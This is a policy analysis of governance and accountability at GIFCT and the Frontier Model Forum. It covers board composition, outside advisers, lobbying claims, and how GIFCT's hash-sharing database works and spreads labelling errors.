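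A trade association such as the FMF can do work that benefits the public, and its members may have a common interest in preventing disasters, so its tax status does not prove that it puts business first. But the law would require GIFCT to serve the public even if its members lost interest, whereas the FMF's public purpose rests on its own mission statement. The FMF could also drop its promise not to lobby and keep its tax status.

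### Does the FMF lobby?

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) states that it "does not engage in lobbying", but its website has a section for public comments, which are formal submissions that organisations make when a government asks for views on a proposed rule or policy. Whether these comments contradict the FMF's statement depends on how lobbying is defined.

American law defines lobbying more narrowly than ordinary speech does. For a business association's taxes, it mainly means trying to influence legislation, by approaching legislators or urging the public to do so, and directly approaching the president or a small group of very senior officials. Ordinary agency rules don't count as legislation. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which determines who must register as a lobbyist, covers contacts with many more officials and includes regulations and policy. But it exempts a reply to an agency's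 published request for comments if the reply goes to the official named in the notice. The FMF can therefore answer such a request with 20 pages on how to regulate its members without lobbying under either definition. It would be lobbying if Meserole privately asked a senator to amend a bill.

The tax return supports the FMF's claim but does not quite prove it. In Siviq's copy, the FMF answered "yes" when asked whether its only lobbying expenditure was in-house and totalled $2,000 or less. An organisation that spent nothing would give the same answer as one that spent $1,900. The return also covers a year in which the FMF had hardly any staff, so it is weak evidence of what the FMF spent on lobbying in 2025 or 2026.

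On this evidence, the statement is probably accurate as a legal claim. But it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the FMF does not try to influence governments, since that is usually why organisations submit comments. The European Union's transparency register, in which organisations declare their efforts to influence EU policy, is closer to the common meaning of lobbying. It includes contributions to consultations, so the same document could count as lobbying in the EU but not in the United States.

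The promise also binds only the FMF. Its members lobby in their own names and can cite its publications as the considered view of the field. Four of the six directors in its latest annual report also have jobs in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. A more informative promise would be to publish every submission to a government, in any country, and to disclose meetings with officials about pending rules.

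### Should companies hold all the votes?

Supporters of company boards can argue that companies bring expertise. GIFCT's 2024 chair, Courtney Gregoire, was Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, and its 2026 chair, David Tessler, directs Meta's policy on dangerous organisations. They know what moderators can do in the first hour after an attack, which few outsiders know. At the FMF, this argument supports involving the companies' staff more than it supports a company board, since most of the directors are policy specialists and the deepest technical knowledge probably lies with the engineers and scientists in its working groups. Expertise is a reason to include companies in both organisations' decisions, but it does not require that they hold every vote.

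Companies may also speak more candidly among themselves, because an executive will hesitate to describe a failed safeguard in front of a government official or a campaigner who might publicise it. This is a serious concern for meetings about live vulnerabilities, but a board mostly deals with budgets, strategy and appointments. Outside directors could take part in those decisions under a duty of confidentiality and stay out of the technical exchanges.

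The best argument for company boards is that they help keep members committed, since neither consortium can force a member to do anything. A director from Meta can get Meta engineers assigned to a project, which a professor of human rights law cannot do. If outsiders controlled the board and voted for something burdensome, the companies could ignore the decision or leave. X has already given up its place on GIFCT's board, and GIFCT had no apparent way to keep it there.

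GIFCT and the Frontier Model Forum are both open to the old objection that people should not be judges in their own cause. The companies whose conduct is in question fund the work and appoint the directors, who oversee the staff who might criticise that conduct. Each of these arrangements is common among trade associations, and none would matter much if the two bodies claimed only to serve their members. But both ask the public to trust them to protect safety, which makes a board where companies hold every vote hard to defend.

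The commitment argument shows why companies need a large share of the votes, but they would keep that share if a minority of directors came from outside the industry. Outside directors could see the budget, question the staff in private, and record a dissent when the board shelved an awkward report, but they could not compel a member to act. At Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which supplies companies with hashes of child sexual abuse images, most trustees have long come from outside the industry. The foundation relies heavily on industry money, and companies continue to join. The definition of terrorist content is far more disputed than that of child sexual abuse images, which makes GIFCT's task harder but also strengthens the case for giving outsiders votes there.

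## What outside advisers can and cannot do

Outsiders have no vote at GIFCT, but since 2020 some have advised the Operating Board through the Independent Advisory Committee (IAC). GIFCT posted the most detailed version of the committee's terms of reference in January 2026. Ten months later it announced a new advisory council, which appears to replace the committee. The FMF promised an advisory board in 2023 but has since stopped mentioning it.

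### One recommendation, from request to reply

GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023), which covers August 2022 to July 2023, includes a request that GIFCT consult the committee early when choosing the dates and location of its yearly summit and designing the agenda. The request was modest, since granting it would have required little of GIFCT and revealed no secrets.

If the committee made the same request under the January 2026 terms, it would first have to approve it by majority vote, and it would record the views of members who disagreed. The chair would then include the request in the annual report, which is due at the end of September, in time to influence the next year's priorities. The committee could also act sooner. It meets at least four times a year, before the board's meetings, and may send the board comments two weeks in advance or make a separate recommendation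 at any time.

The board must then "issue a formal response and structured feedback". This is the committee's most valuable right, because directors who have to answer a recommendation must at least read it and form a view.

The board does not have to follow the advisers' recommendations. If they made a request about the summit's dates, the board could reply that GIFCT's staff choose them, and the matter would end there. The terms set no deadline for the reply and do not require the board to publish it. A request with far more at stake, such as letting an outside auditor examine the hash-sharing database, would go through the same process and could end the same way.

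In August 2026, GIFCT's governance page had the committee's annual reports for 2023 and 2024, but only one response from the board and no report for 2025. Readers of the page could therefore see the board's response to at most one year's advice.

The committee's advice has sometimes preceded real change, as with the elected seats on the board. It deserves only part of the credit for those, because others also recommended them and the smaller members stood to gain. In Bovens's terms, the committee can ask the board for an explanation and pass judgement, but it cannot impose consequences. It can at most embarrass the board, and only if the public can see both the advice and the board's response.

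### The chair

The committee elects its chair for up to two years, and the chair may not represent a government or a member company. The chair sits on the Operating Board without a vote. The seat is still useful because the chair can object before the board decides, whereas the annual report may arrive months afterward.

The board helps choose the chair. It writes the description of the role, subject to the committee's approval, then advertises the post and takes the committee's advice on a shortlist. After the election it endorses the winner. The terms include no procedure for refusing to endorse, so that step looks like a formality, and the job description probably matters more. A description that required long experience inside technology companies, for example, would exclude many critics before anyone voted. The board can also ask the vice-chair to take over temporarily if the chair breaks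 the terms of reference or a majority of the committee complains. The terms do not specify who decides whether the chair has broken them.

GIFCT pays the chair as a contractor. It has good reason to, since the chair sets agendas, leads the writing of the annual report, fills vacancies and helps to manage the committee's secretariat. If the post were unpaid, only people with generous employers or private means could take it. But the chair's income comes from the organisation whose performance the chair is supposed to assess. GIFCT could reduce the problem by fixing the fee for a whole term and publishing it. The secretariat is in a similar position, as GIFCT employs its staff and manages them alone whenever the committee has no chair.

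The committee's first chair was Bjørn Ihler, a Norwegian who survived the 2011 terrorist attack on Utøya and later co-founded an institute that works against radicalisation (GIFCT, 2020). Ghayda Hassan held the post for about three years. Jonathan Russell, who had been vice-chair, succeeded Hassan in October 2025 (GIFCT, 2025). Russell works for the non-profit Violence Prevention Network and used to work on terrorism prevention in Meta's safety policy team. The committee's terms exclude only current company representatives, and someone who has worked at Meta may be better at recognising a weak excuse from a platform. Still, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether a former employee of one of GIFCT's founders, now paid by GIFCT, is independent enough to lead its outside advisers.

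### What advisers may see and say

The board sends the committee summarised minutes of its meetings, and the committee sends back its own summaries. Whoever writes a summary decides how much of a disagreement to include. GIFCT's staff must also share relevant board papers before the committee meets and answer its requests for information "to the extent it is possible".

Advisers are not entitled to inspect the hash-sharing database or a member company's records. An adviser who suspected that members were sharing hashes of news footage could ask GIFCT about it but could not insist on checking the database.

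The committee meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Officials and company staff probably speak more freely as a result, but a member who sees a government press for wider content removal cannot tell the public which government it was.

The code of conduct may also discourage members from criticising GIFCT in public. The committee can expel a member whose conduct harms its reputation or GIFCT's, if two-thirds of its members agree that the person's position has become untenable. Expulsion for honest criticism seems unlikely, because it would take 14 votes on a committee of 20 and the board has no vote. But the clause might still deter campaigners whose job is to criticise technology companies from applying.

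### Conflicts of interest

Committee members should not normally seek money from GIFCT or join its working groups. A member who wants an exception must tell the chair, who can take the request to the full committee. Members must also sign a conflict-of-interest policy within 30 days of joining, and they must leave discussions that affect their own finances or their employer's.

The policy has a large exception for GIFCT member companies that start a specialised project and need to contract an adviser for that person's expertise. A company with a seat on the board could therefore pay somewho sits on the committee advising the board. Few people know the propaganda of a particular armed group well, and a rule that made them choose between advising GIFCT and working for any of its 44 members would drive some away. Publicly disclosing these contracts would be a sensible compromise, but the terms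 do not require it.

The rules on working groups are also confusing. One passage says active committee members should not take part directly, but another says they are expected to contribute to the groups' projects "where appropriate".

### What changed after 2021

GIFCT had adopted interim terms in 2021, and the later version is stronger in most respects.

| | Interim terms, 2021 | Terms posted in January 2026 |
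|---|---|---|
| Board's reply to advice | No duty to reply | Formal response and structured feedback |
| Committee's decisions | Consensus, with a vote in exceptional cases | Majority vote, with dissenting views |
| Minutes | No exchange | Board and committee exchange summaries |
| Chair's pay | Not mentioned | Paid by GIFCT as a contractor |
| Limit on officials | Governments may not hold a majority of seats | The same, and at least 60% of members non-governmental |
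| Conflicts of interest | Declare the interest and withdraw | The same, plus a signed policy and limits on GIFCT funding |
| GIFCT's membership criteria | Committee evaluates them | Committee advises on them |
| Access to the board | Time for civil society members to talk to the board | Board's chair or a representative joins quarterly meetings |

The duty to reply is the biggest improvement, because in 2021 the board could have left a report unanswered without breaking any rule. Majority voting also helps. When a committee needs consensus, a few governments can hold out until a recommendation is too vague for anyone to object to, but under the newer terms they can only record their dissent.

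Other edits weakened the committee slightly. In 2021 its role was to "evaluate" GIFCT's membership criteria and "assess" its performance, but under the later terms it advises on both. It must also now coordinate with GIFCT and legal advisers when it ensures that GIFCT's work respects human rights. These changes may make little practical difference, since the committee still reports each year on GIFCT's progress, but they shift its role slightly from assessing GIFCT towards advising it.

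GIFCT's *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee*, its 2025 advertisement for new committee members, listed evaluating whether member companies keep their commitments as one of the duties. Neither set of terms includes this task, which seems to have disappeared. It would have been the committee's most important job, because GIFCT has a small staff and removes no posts, while its members decide every day what billions of people can see.

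### Who gets a seat

The January 2026 terms provide for six to eight governments, two or three intergovernmental bodies and 12 to 15 non-governmental members. They also require at least 60 per cent of the committee to be non-governmental, but some of the permitted combinations fall short of that. With every group at its maximum, for example, 15 of 26 members would be non-governmental, or about 58 per cent.

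The 60 per cent rule requires at least one and a half times as many non-governmental members as official ones (governments and intergovernmental bodies together). A committee of six governments, two intergovernmental bodies and 12 others meets the rule exactly, since 12 of its 20 members are non-governmental. If two more governments and one more intergovernmental body join, the non-governmental share falls to 12 out of 23, or 52 per cent, and the committee breaks the rule.

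| Official members | Others needed for 60% | Possible with 12 to 15 seats? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | Yes |
| 9 | 14 | Yes |
| 10 | 15 | Yes, if every seat is filled |
| 11 | 17 | No |

GIFCT cannot fill all 11 official seats that its own terms allow without breaking the 60 per cent rule for non-governmental members. Even with all 15 non-governmental seats taken, the committee would be only 58 per cent non-governmental. Of the 24 combinations of seats within the permitted ranges, 14 break the rule.

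The committee of August 2026 seems to have had just enough non-governmental members to meet the rule. GIFCT listed six governments, two intergovernmental bodies and ten civil society members, besides the chair and vice-chair. If the vice-chair, like the chair, was non-governmental, then 12 of the 20 members were, or 60 per cent. One resignation from civil society would have reduced the share to 58 per cent until GIFCT found a replacement.

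The rule still improves on the original committee, which was 57 per cent non-governmental. Academics, who held most of those seats, may no longer outnumber other civil society members. However, the 60 per cent rule covers membership, not attendance. A meeting needs 60 per cent of the members, or 12 out of 20, and those 12 could include all eight officials, who would then have twice as many votes as the other four members combined. This is unlikely, since members who attend fewer than three meetings a year lose their seats, but a rule about who must be present would prevent it.

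The range of governments has narrowed. Tech Against Terrorism (2020) named Ghana and Japan among the first members, and GIFCT's *Who We Are* still listed Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in April 2024. By August 2026 none of these four was a member, and the six governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. None is from Africa, Asia or Latin America, although the terms require both governments and civil society to "reflect global diversity". The non-governmental members are more varied, but nine of the ten on the August list sat as individuals. A well-informed individual can give excellent advice, but will find it harder to commit an organisation's staff to a long dispute with the board or to speak for the people whose posts GIFCT's members remove.

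### The groups that stayed away

In the letter APC published, the fifteen organisations that refused to apply in 2020 predicted that officials would use their place on the committee to press companies to remove lawful speech under the companies' own content rules. A government usually needs a legal basis to order a post removed, and the author may be able to challenge the order in court. If an official instead persuades a company that the post breaks its rules, the company may remove it worldwide without a judge considering the case. The organisations expected companies to remove journalism and evidence of war crimes this way.

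The letter's signatories also thought that membership would compromise them. Some civil society groups receive money from governments that would sit on the committee with them, and others face surveillance or reprisals from governments. This was a practical concern for signatories such as the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Syrian Archive, which preserves videos of human rights violations. They argued that even without threats, a campaigner and a law enforcement official do not meet as equals.

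This last objection is stronger than GIFCT's formal rules suggest. A ministry can propose laws and fines, so companies have reasons to listen to its representative that don't apply to a professor, even though all the committee's recommendations are equally non-binding. Taking away all the committee's votes would not remove those reasons. In August 2026, Canada's seat belonged to its public safety department and Australia's to its home affairs department, whose main concern is security.

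GIFCT's terms provide some protection. The only governments that may join the committee are members of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that have promised to support human rights online, and governments may not hold a majority of the seats. These rules keep out the most repressive governments and stop the others from outvoting everyone else. But they don't prevent private pressure, and a coalition member can still ask companies to remove too much.

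The fifteen groups asked GIFCT's members for an independent public assessment of the risks to human rights, an outside audit of the material behind the shared hashes, and much more public information about how GIFCT works. They added that "transparency to the IAC alone is insufficient", because the companies' decisions affect people everywhere. The exchange of summarised minutes does not meet that standard, because it informs only the advisers, who number about 20.

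Because the groups stayed away, the committee lost people who would have pressed hardest for an audit, and the seats went to others more willing to work with GIFCT. But GIFCT published a human rights assessment in July 2021, some 17 months after the letter, so the groups may have achieved as much from outside as they would have on the committee. The assessment can't be credited to the letter alone, nor the elected directors to the committee alone. Both cases suggest that GIFCT listens more when several groups ask for the same thing in public.

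### The Independent Advisory Council

In August 2026 GIFCT's executive director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, published an article in GIFCT's *News & Updates* on the "critical role" of engaging with people outside the industry. On 2 October GIFCT announced that it would change how it engaged with them, and on 18 November it introduced a "New Independent Advisory Council". GIFCT wrote both announcements with its Operating Board.

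The next day, in its account of a forum for member companies, GIFCT described the change as a move towards "a more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". It presented the change and the additional elected seat as part of the board's work to strengthen GIFCT's governance. The Council therefore seems to be the committee's successor, but it is unclear from this account which of the committee's powers it inherits.

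Each of the three adjectives could describe an improvement. A standing committee of 20 is a clumsy way to get advice on a subject such as extremism in video games, which perhaps two of its members know well. A more flexible body could call in the right people for each subject and integrate them into the working groups, something the committee's conflict rules discouraged.

The same changes could make the advisers less independent. Committee members with fixed seats can raise subjects the board would rather avoid, but experts whom GIFCT invites for a particular project mostly answer the questions it asks. People who help design a tool are also poorly placed to judge it afterwards. Choosing advisers for their expertise may also leave out people affected by GIFCT's work, such as activists whose own footage keeps disappearing, who have more reason to complain than researchers do.

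Whether the Council improves on the committee depends on whether it has kept five of the committee's rights: the board's duty to reply, the seat on the board, the exchange of minutes, the advisers' election of their own chair, and the 60 per cent rule. If it has kept all five, greater flexibility would probably make it more useful than the committee. But if the board no longer has to reply, it will be as free to ignore its advisers as it was in 2021.

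The committee could do little to defend these rights. Its terms of reference contain no procedure for amending them or for closing the committee, so it had no veto over its own replacement. Both the 2021 and 2026 versions are labelled "draft" terms. GIFCT could protect its advisers better by writing their main rights into its bylaws, where a change would at least require a formal board decision.

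### The FMF's missing advisory board

When the founding companies launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they promised to establish an Advisory Board "over the coming months". Its members would come from a range of backgrounds and help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. The companies also planned to consult governments and civil society within weeks.

Fourteen months later, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) still listed the advisory board on its website as a plan. It said its work "will also be informed by" a "global" board of leaders from across the field, including academics and civil society. This was slightly weaker than the companies' original promise of a board that would help to guide strategy. When the FMF described its governance again in September 2026, it mentioned only the executive director and the operating board of company representatives.

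None of these three descriptions named an adviser, and the last one dropped the advisory board without explanation. A board might have met privately, but the 2024 description used the future tense and the 2026 one did not mention a board, so it is more likely that the FMF never appointed one. The FMF also changed one of its aims from advancing "independent research" in 2024 to advancing "the science" of AI safety and security by 2026. That may only be tidier wording, but it removed another reference to people outside the companies.

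The FMF may have had several reasons for dropping the plan. It had hardly any staff at first, and choosing advisers takes time. People who study AI safety disagree sharply about how dangerous the technology is, so almost any selection would have annoyed somebody. The FMF's members also share information about flaws that criminals could exploit, which they would not want to show to a large committee.

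Secrecy is the weakest of these reasons. Advisers could discuss the FMF's priorities, or whether a recommended practice is strict enough, without seeing the details of any flaw. GIFCT also handles sensitive material, including footage from attacks still under way, and it kept a committee of about 20 advisers without giving them access to its database. A lack of money is not a convincing excuse either, since the FMF's members include six of the world's richest technology companies.

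The FMF was free to drop its plan for an advisory board, and doing so was only a small failure of integrity in Buchanan and Keohane's sense. Not explaining the decision is harder to excuse, because the promise of a board was one reason to trust the FMF before it had a track record.

Despite its faults, GIFCT's arrangement gave one group of outsiders, the committee, the right to an answer from the board. If the board ignored a recommendation, the committee could cite the rule it had broken. A university researcher who thinks an FMF safety practice is too weak can write to the FMF or publish a criticism, and FMF members may well take the point seriously. But no published FMF rule obliges anyone there to reply.

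## How the hash-sharing database works and why critics call it opaque

Most criticism of GIFCT concerns its hash-sharing database, which its outside advisers may ask about but not inspect. The database stores hashes, not the videos or images themselves, and members compare these hashes with what people upload to their services. At the end of 2025, GIFCT named 23 services that used the database or were connecting to it.

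### One video, two companies

Suppose a supporter of an armed group posts a two-minute recruitment video on a video site that is a GIFCT member. A moderator watches it and decides that it breaks the site's own rules on terrorism. The site then removes the video, which it could have done without GIFCT.

To warn other members, the site runs the file through a program that computes a hash. The site checks that the video fits GIFCT's inclusion rules, labels the hash and uploads it. According to GIFCT's page about the database, the labels describe the type of content, any terrorist group connected with it, and the behaviour involved, such as recruitment. The site does not upload the video or any information about the person who posted it.

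A week later somebody posts the same video on a chat service that is also a member. The service computes a hash of the upload, automatically compares it with the database and finds a match. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the service then flags the upload for a human reviewer, who can confirm the match and act under the service's own policies. The reviewer might delete the post, or leave it up if a journalist posted the video with commentary.

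Sharing hashes saves work, especially for small companies, because the second reviewer mainly has to consider the context. Douek gives the example of JustPaste.it, which a young Polish man, Mariusz Żurawek, was running alone when ISIS supporters began using it for propaganda. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic and could have removed all Arabic content, but joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic solution. Shared hashes can therefore protect lawful speech when the alternative is a cruder filter.

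A shared hash does not trigger removal by itself, but GIFCT "does not dictate how hashes should be used". Although members must follow a code of conduct, they otherwise seem free to block every match without a second reviewer looking at it, even though much depends on that review.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

The database accepts both exact and perceptual hashes. An exact hash, such as one produced by MD5 or SHA-256, almost never matches anything but an identical file. Changing a single pixel of an image completely changes its exact hash, so anyone can avoid a match by saving a slightly altered copy.

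Pictures that look similar have similar perceptual hashes. GIFCT's members use PDQ for images and TMK for videos. To hash an image, a company converts it to black and white and shrinks it to a standard size, according to a GIFCT explanation that Kramer quotes. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark down to fine detail. PDQ keeps 256 of the broadest patterns and records a 1 for each whose strength is above the median and a 0 for the rest, producing a 256-bit string. Slight blurring or a small logo changes few of these bits because it mostly affects the fine detail that PDQ leaves out.

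A computer compares two images by counting the positions where their hashes differ. For example, the 16-bit segments 1011 0010 1110 0101 and 1011 0110 1110 0001 differ in two places. The computer counts the differences across all 256 bits and declares a match if the total is no higher than a chosen threshold. The table illustrates this for a still from the recruitment video, with an invented threshold of 30 and invented counts.

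| Image compared with the original still | Differing bits | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| The same still, saved at lower quality | 6 | Yes |
| The same still in a news report, with a broadcaster's logo | 22 | Yes |
| The same still, heavily cropped | 74 | No |
| An unrelated photograph | 126 | No |

If the hash bits of two unrelated images agreed only by chance, about 128 would differ, with a standard deviation of about eight. A difference of 30 bits is more than 12 standard deviations below that average, so chance alone would almost never produce a match. Real photographs with similar layouts can differ by fewer bits than chance predicts, but the news report is a more serious problem. It matches because it contains the same picture, and the hash holds no information about who posted the picture or why.

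Changing the threshold does not solve this. A threshold of 10 would avoid flagging the news report, but it would also miss propaganda with a small logo added. A threshold of 80 would catch the cropped copy, but also more pictures that only resemble the original.

### What the database contains

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts), an average of almost six hashes per item. One reason is that people edit a video until it no longer matches, and members then add a hash of the new version.

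The total number of hashes grew by about 123,500 during 2025, but GIFCT reported the same number of distinct items as a year earlier. Either most of the new hashes were for altered copies of material already in the database, or the number of new items roughly matched the number that members deleted.

About 92 per cent of the hashes have a behaviour label. Glorification of terrorist acts accounts for 76 per cent of these labels, graphic violence for 16 per cent, recruitment and instruction for 6 per cent, and imminent, credible threats for 2 per cent. Roughly 1.7 million hashes are therefore labelled as glorification, which is probably the most disputable of the four categories. Deciding whether footage of a militant's funeral celebrates him or reports his death takes more judgement than recognising that a video shows a killing. According to Douek, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur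 on freedom of expression, objected that such labels require companies to make "legal decisions, and fine ones at that".

### How the inclusion rules widened

The database was originally limited to material linked to the UN sanctions list. This had the advantage that a company could check a name against a list it had not written and could not change. But the list left out white supremacists, and GIFCT has acknowledged an "Islamist extremist-bias" in the wider field of counter-terrorism. In 2019 the exception for the Christchurch video became a general rule covering material from attackers who stream or record their own violence, whether or not they belong to a listed group.

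GIFCT widened the rules again after publishing a review by outside experts and member companies in 2021. Digital Watch's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism expands its database* lists three additions: attackers' manifestos, terrorist publications with an organisation's branding, and web addresses where Tech Against Terrorism had found terrorist content. GIFCT reported that it had implemented the manifesto and web address changes in 2022.

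These additions raise new difficulties because journalists, researchers and courts have good reasons to share a manifesto, and the page at a web address can change after a member has added its hash. But texts still make up only about 200 of the database's 408,000 distinct items.

GIFCT no longer follows any single government's list. A hash can now qualify because the content it represents is connected to a group on the UN list, involves a certain type of behaviour, or relates to a particular attack. GIFCT bases its thresholds on what it calls "areas of broad consensus amongst members". The change makes the rules less dependent on governments' priorities. It also gives companies more discretion, because a moderator can look up a group's name but has to judge whether a video glorifies terrorism.

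The day after the companies announced the database, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warned in *Takedown Collaboration by Private Companies Creates Troubling Precedent* (2016) that without a clear definition of what the database could include, companies would face pressure to add many kinds of disturbing material. The prediction was partly right, as the rules have since expanded. But each expansion so far followed either an attack or a published review, and GIFCT has kept to material connected with terrorism and mass violence.

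### Sharing hashes during an attack

In 2025, GIFCT members exchanged information about 113 violent incidents, only 14 of which led to a formal activation of GIFCT's Incident Response Framework.

GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes the three types of activation the framework has had since September 2025. The table shows how often GIFCT used each type in 2026, counted from its *Incident Response Activity*.

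| Type | When GIFCT uses it | Opens sharing of hashes from the attack? | Activations in 2026, to 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident | The attacker or an accomplice produced images or video of the attack | Yes | 10 |
| Digital Footprint Incident | The attacker had a significant online presence but produced no media during the attack | No | 7 |
| Incident Advisory | The facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | No | 11 |

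The Operating Board must formally approve a Perpetrator Content Incident before members can add hashes of the attacker's material with a label for that attack. A bystander's video does not qualify. This limit is useful because witnesses often record evidence that investigators and journalists need.

GIFCT activated the framework in this way after an attack in Schongau, Germany, in July 2026. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) records that the activation began at 3.22 p.m. US Eastern time on 8 July, when members were already exchanging information, and ended 23 hours later. GIFCT notified its members, the German government and its advisory committee. Members added hashes for about four visually distinct items, compared with about 870 that they quickly identified after the Buffalo attack in 2022.

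A low number could mean that members stopped the material before many people copied it, that few people tried to copy it, or that members missed most of the copies. Douek similarly objects that when GIFCT announced about 800 hashes after Christchurch, outsiders could not tell what proportion of the altered videos the hashes covered, or whether they also covered legitimate news reports that used part of the footage.

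Speed matters because people evidently go on altering and reposting a few notorious videos for years. A stabbing that an attacker streamed from Odintsovo, near Moscow, on 16 December 2025 had produced 6,652 hashes by the end of that month. The 2022 killing of a man in Udaipur, India, accounts for 119,764 hashes, more than the 90,772 from Christchurch. Udaipur, Christchurch, Buffalo and the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, together account for 95 per cent of all hashes labelled with a specific attack.

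Activations that open hash sharing rose from two in all of 2025 to ten in 2026 by 10 November, six of them between mid-September and late October. GIFCT's revised framework is broader, so part of the increase may come from the new rules. Moderators now have to judge new material more often under time pressure, when mistakes are most likely.

### How one wrong label spreads

In a hypothetical example, an activist films the aftermath of an air strike and posts her video on 12 services that use the database. An armed group copies the footage into its propaganda. A moderator at one service mistakes the activist's original for the group's version, removes it, labels it as glorification and adds its hash to the database.

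Without a shared database, each of the other 11 services would have to make the same mistake separately. If each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the activist could expect to lose her video from about 1.5 services:

1 + (11 × 0.05) = 1.55

Now suppose that four of the other services block every match automatically, while seven ask a person to review it. These reviewers know that another company has judged the video to be terrorist content, so they uphold the label 40 per cent of the time. The expected number of removals is then almost eight:

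1 + 4 + (7 × 0.4) = 7.8

The same mistake now does about five times as much damage. Automatic blocking and deference to the first company account for the whole difference. If all 11 services reviewed the video uninfluenced by the label, the expected total would fall back to 1.55.

CDT predicted both kinds of behaviour in 2016. It expected small companies to block every match because they could not afford careful reviews, and thought any company would find it awkward to defend a post that its peers had rejected. It saw only a "razor thin" chance that the database would become anything other than a list of material that all the participating services banned. GIFCT could test this prediction by publishing how often members leave matching posts up, but its reports for 2024 and 2025 contain no such figure.

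The activist might receive eight notices, each citing a different company's rules. GIFCT describes no requirement that companies tell her a shared hash was involved, so she could reasonably conclude that all eight had independently found her video unacceptable. If she appeals to one company and wins, it can restore her post. But the hash stays in the database unless somebody removes it, and the other seven companies have no particular reason to review their decisions.

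CDT also asked whether a user in this position would know that hash sharing was the cause, whether she could appeal to a central body, and whether a company that discovered its own mistake could alert the others. Members can now comment on one another's hashes and remove those they added themselves, which addresses the last question. GIFCT has not set up a central appeal for users, and its *FAQs* direct questions about specific content to member companies, which is little help to someone who doesn't know which company added the hash.

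Mistakes on other trusted lists have had similar effects. Douek recounts that in 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation put an album cover by the rock band Scorpions on its list of child abuse images. British internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain temporarily could not edit Wikipedia. In April 2019 a French government unit told the Internet Archive to remove more than 500 web addresses as "terrorist propaganda". They included a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings and a page of public-domain texts from Project Gutenberg. GIFCT had no part in either case, but the French one shows that an official body can badly misidentify terrorist material.

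### What GIFCT has disclosed about errors

GIFCT accepts that the database needs correction, but its last two annual reports give no count of wrong labels. The closest figure they give is that, at the end of 2025, other members had commented on about 2 per cent of hashes, or 48,000. The "vast majority" of these comments agreed with the label and the decision to include the hash.

Some members therefore disagreed, but "vast majority" could describe very different error rates. If, hypothetically, members had objected to 5 per cent of the 48,000 hashes, 2,400 would be disputed. Even the true figure would be weak evidence about the other 98 per cent of the database, because members probably don't choose at random which hashes to comment on.

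GIFCT also reported that members reviewed their hashes in 2024 and deleted enough of them to reduce the total slightly. It said members had "deemed no longer needed" the hashes they deleted, which could include mistakes as well as duplicates and outdated material. GIFCT lists possible reasons for deletion, including a poor fit with the inclusion rules, an objection from another member and a change in how extremists use the content, but it doesn't report how many hashes were deleted for each reason.

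A member may also delete a hash because it no longer has the original file. Companies keep removed material for a limited time, partly to comply with privacy law. But members don't have to delete these hashes, and a hash is very hard to check once the original file is gone. No one can turn it back into a video, so a reviewer would have to wait for another copy to appear. The measures that protect users' privacy can therefore make mistakes harder to find.

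When a member leaves, it may be unclear who should correct mistakes in the hashes it added. X, a founding member that had been able to contribute hashes from the start, left GIFCT in 2025 and no longer appears among the database's users. GIFCT said X left to focus on its internal safety work, but did not explain in its report for that year who would now correct any hashes X had added.

GIFCT's public records contain at least one inconsistency. Its report for 2024 lists seven activations of the incident framework that year, including one for Mumbai in February and one for Aleppo in December. The current list on its website omits both and has only five for 2024. This may be a clerical error or a later reclassification, and it probably harmed nobody. Outsiders can notice the inconsistency because both lists are public, but nobody outside GIFCT and its members can compare the database's labels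 with the videos they describe.

### The "content cartel" argument

Douek defines content cartels as arrangements in which platforms cooperate to remove content or people "without adequate oversight". The term is an analogy to price-fixing by companies that should compete. This cooperation makes it harder for the public to identify which company made a decision and hold it responsible.

In 2020 she complained that only members knew what was in the database or who had added each item, and that nobody independent had an established way to audit or challenge an entry. She wanted companies to keep cooperating, since she thought some threats were too widespread for any one platform to handle. But she wanted outside oversight in place before they extended the model to even more disputed material, such as hate speech and manipulated videos.

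GIFCT answers that each member applies its own policies, so no company can force another to remove anything. This is an important difference from a price-fixing cartel, and if every member judges each match for itself, one company's mistake should not spread far. But without figures on how many matches members review and how often they reject the shared label, outsiders cannot tell how much independent judgement members exercise in practice.

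GIFCT has become more open since Douek wrote, and now publishes its inclusion rules and a breakdown of the database by label. In 2024 it asked the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), an American research centre, to lead a review with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes proposals to make the inclusion criteria more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT said it would implement them during 2025.

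With these improvements, outsiders know much more about what members are supposed to add to the database. But the public still cannot find out who added an item or check whether it belongs there, so Douek's central complaint remains valid.

People who want companies to remove more extremist material have also complained about secrecy. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns for stricter removal, attended a webinar on hashing held by GIFCT and Tech Against Terrorism and published an article titled *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*. Without better information, neither side can show whether members remove too much or too little.

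### Filtering as prior restraint

Emma Llansó, who worked on free expression at CDT, had long criticised the database's lack of transparency and accountability. In a 2020 article on automated moderation, she raised a more fundamental objection, comparing filters that check posts before publication to prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of penalising it afterwards. Human rights law treats prior restraint with great suspicion because it silences people before anyone else can hear and judge what they say.

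An upload filter checks everyone's posts to stop a few. Llansó argued that greater accuracy would not fix this, because people would still need a program's approval before they could speak. The filter also keeps the public from seeing what it blocks, so only the person who tried to post it can object. When a company deletes a post that has been online for a day, other people may have seen it and can object too.

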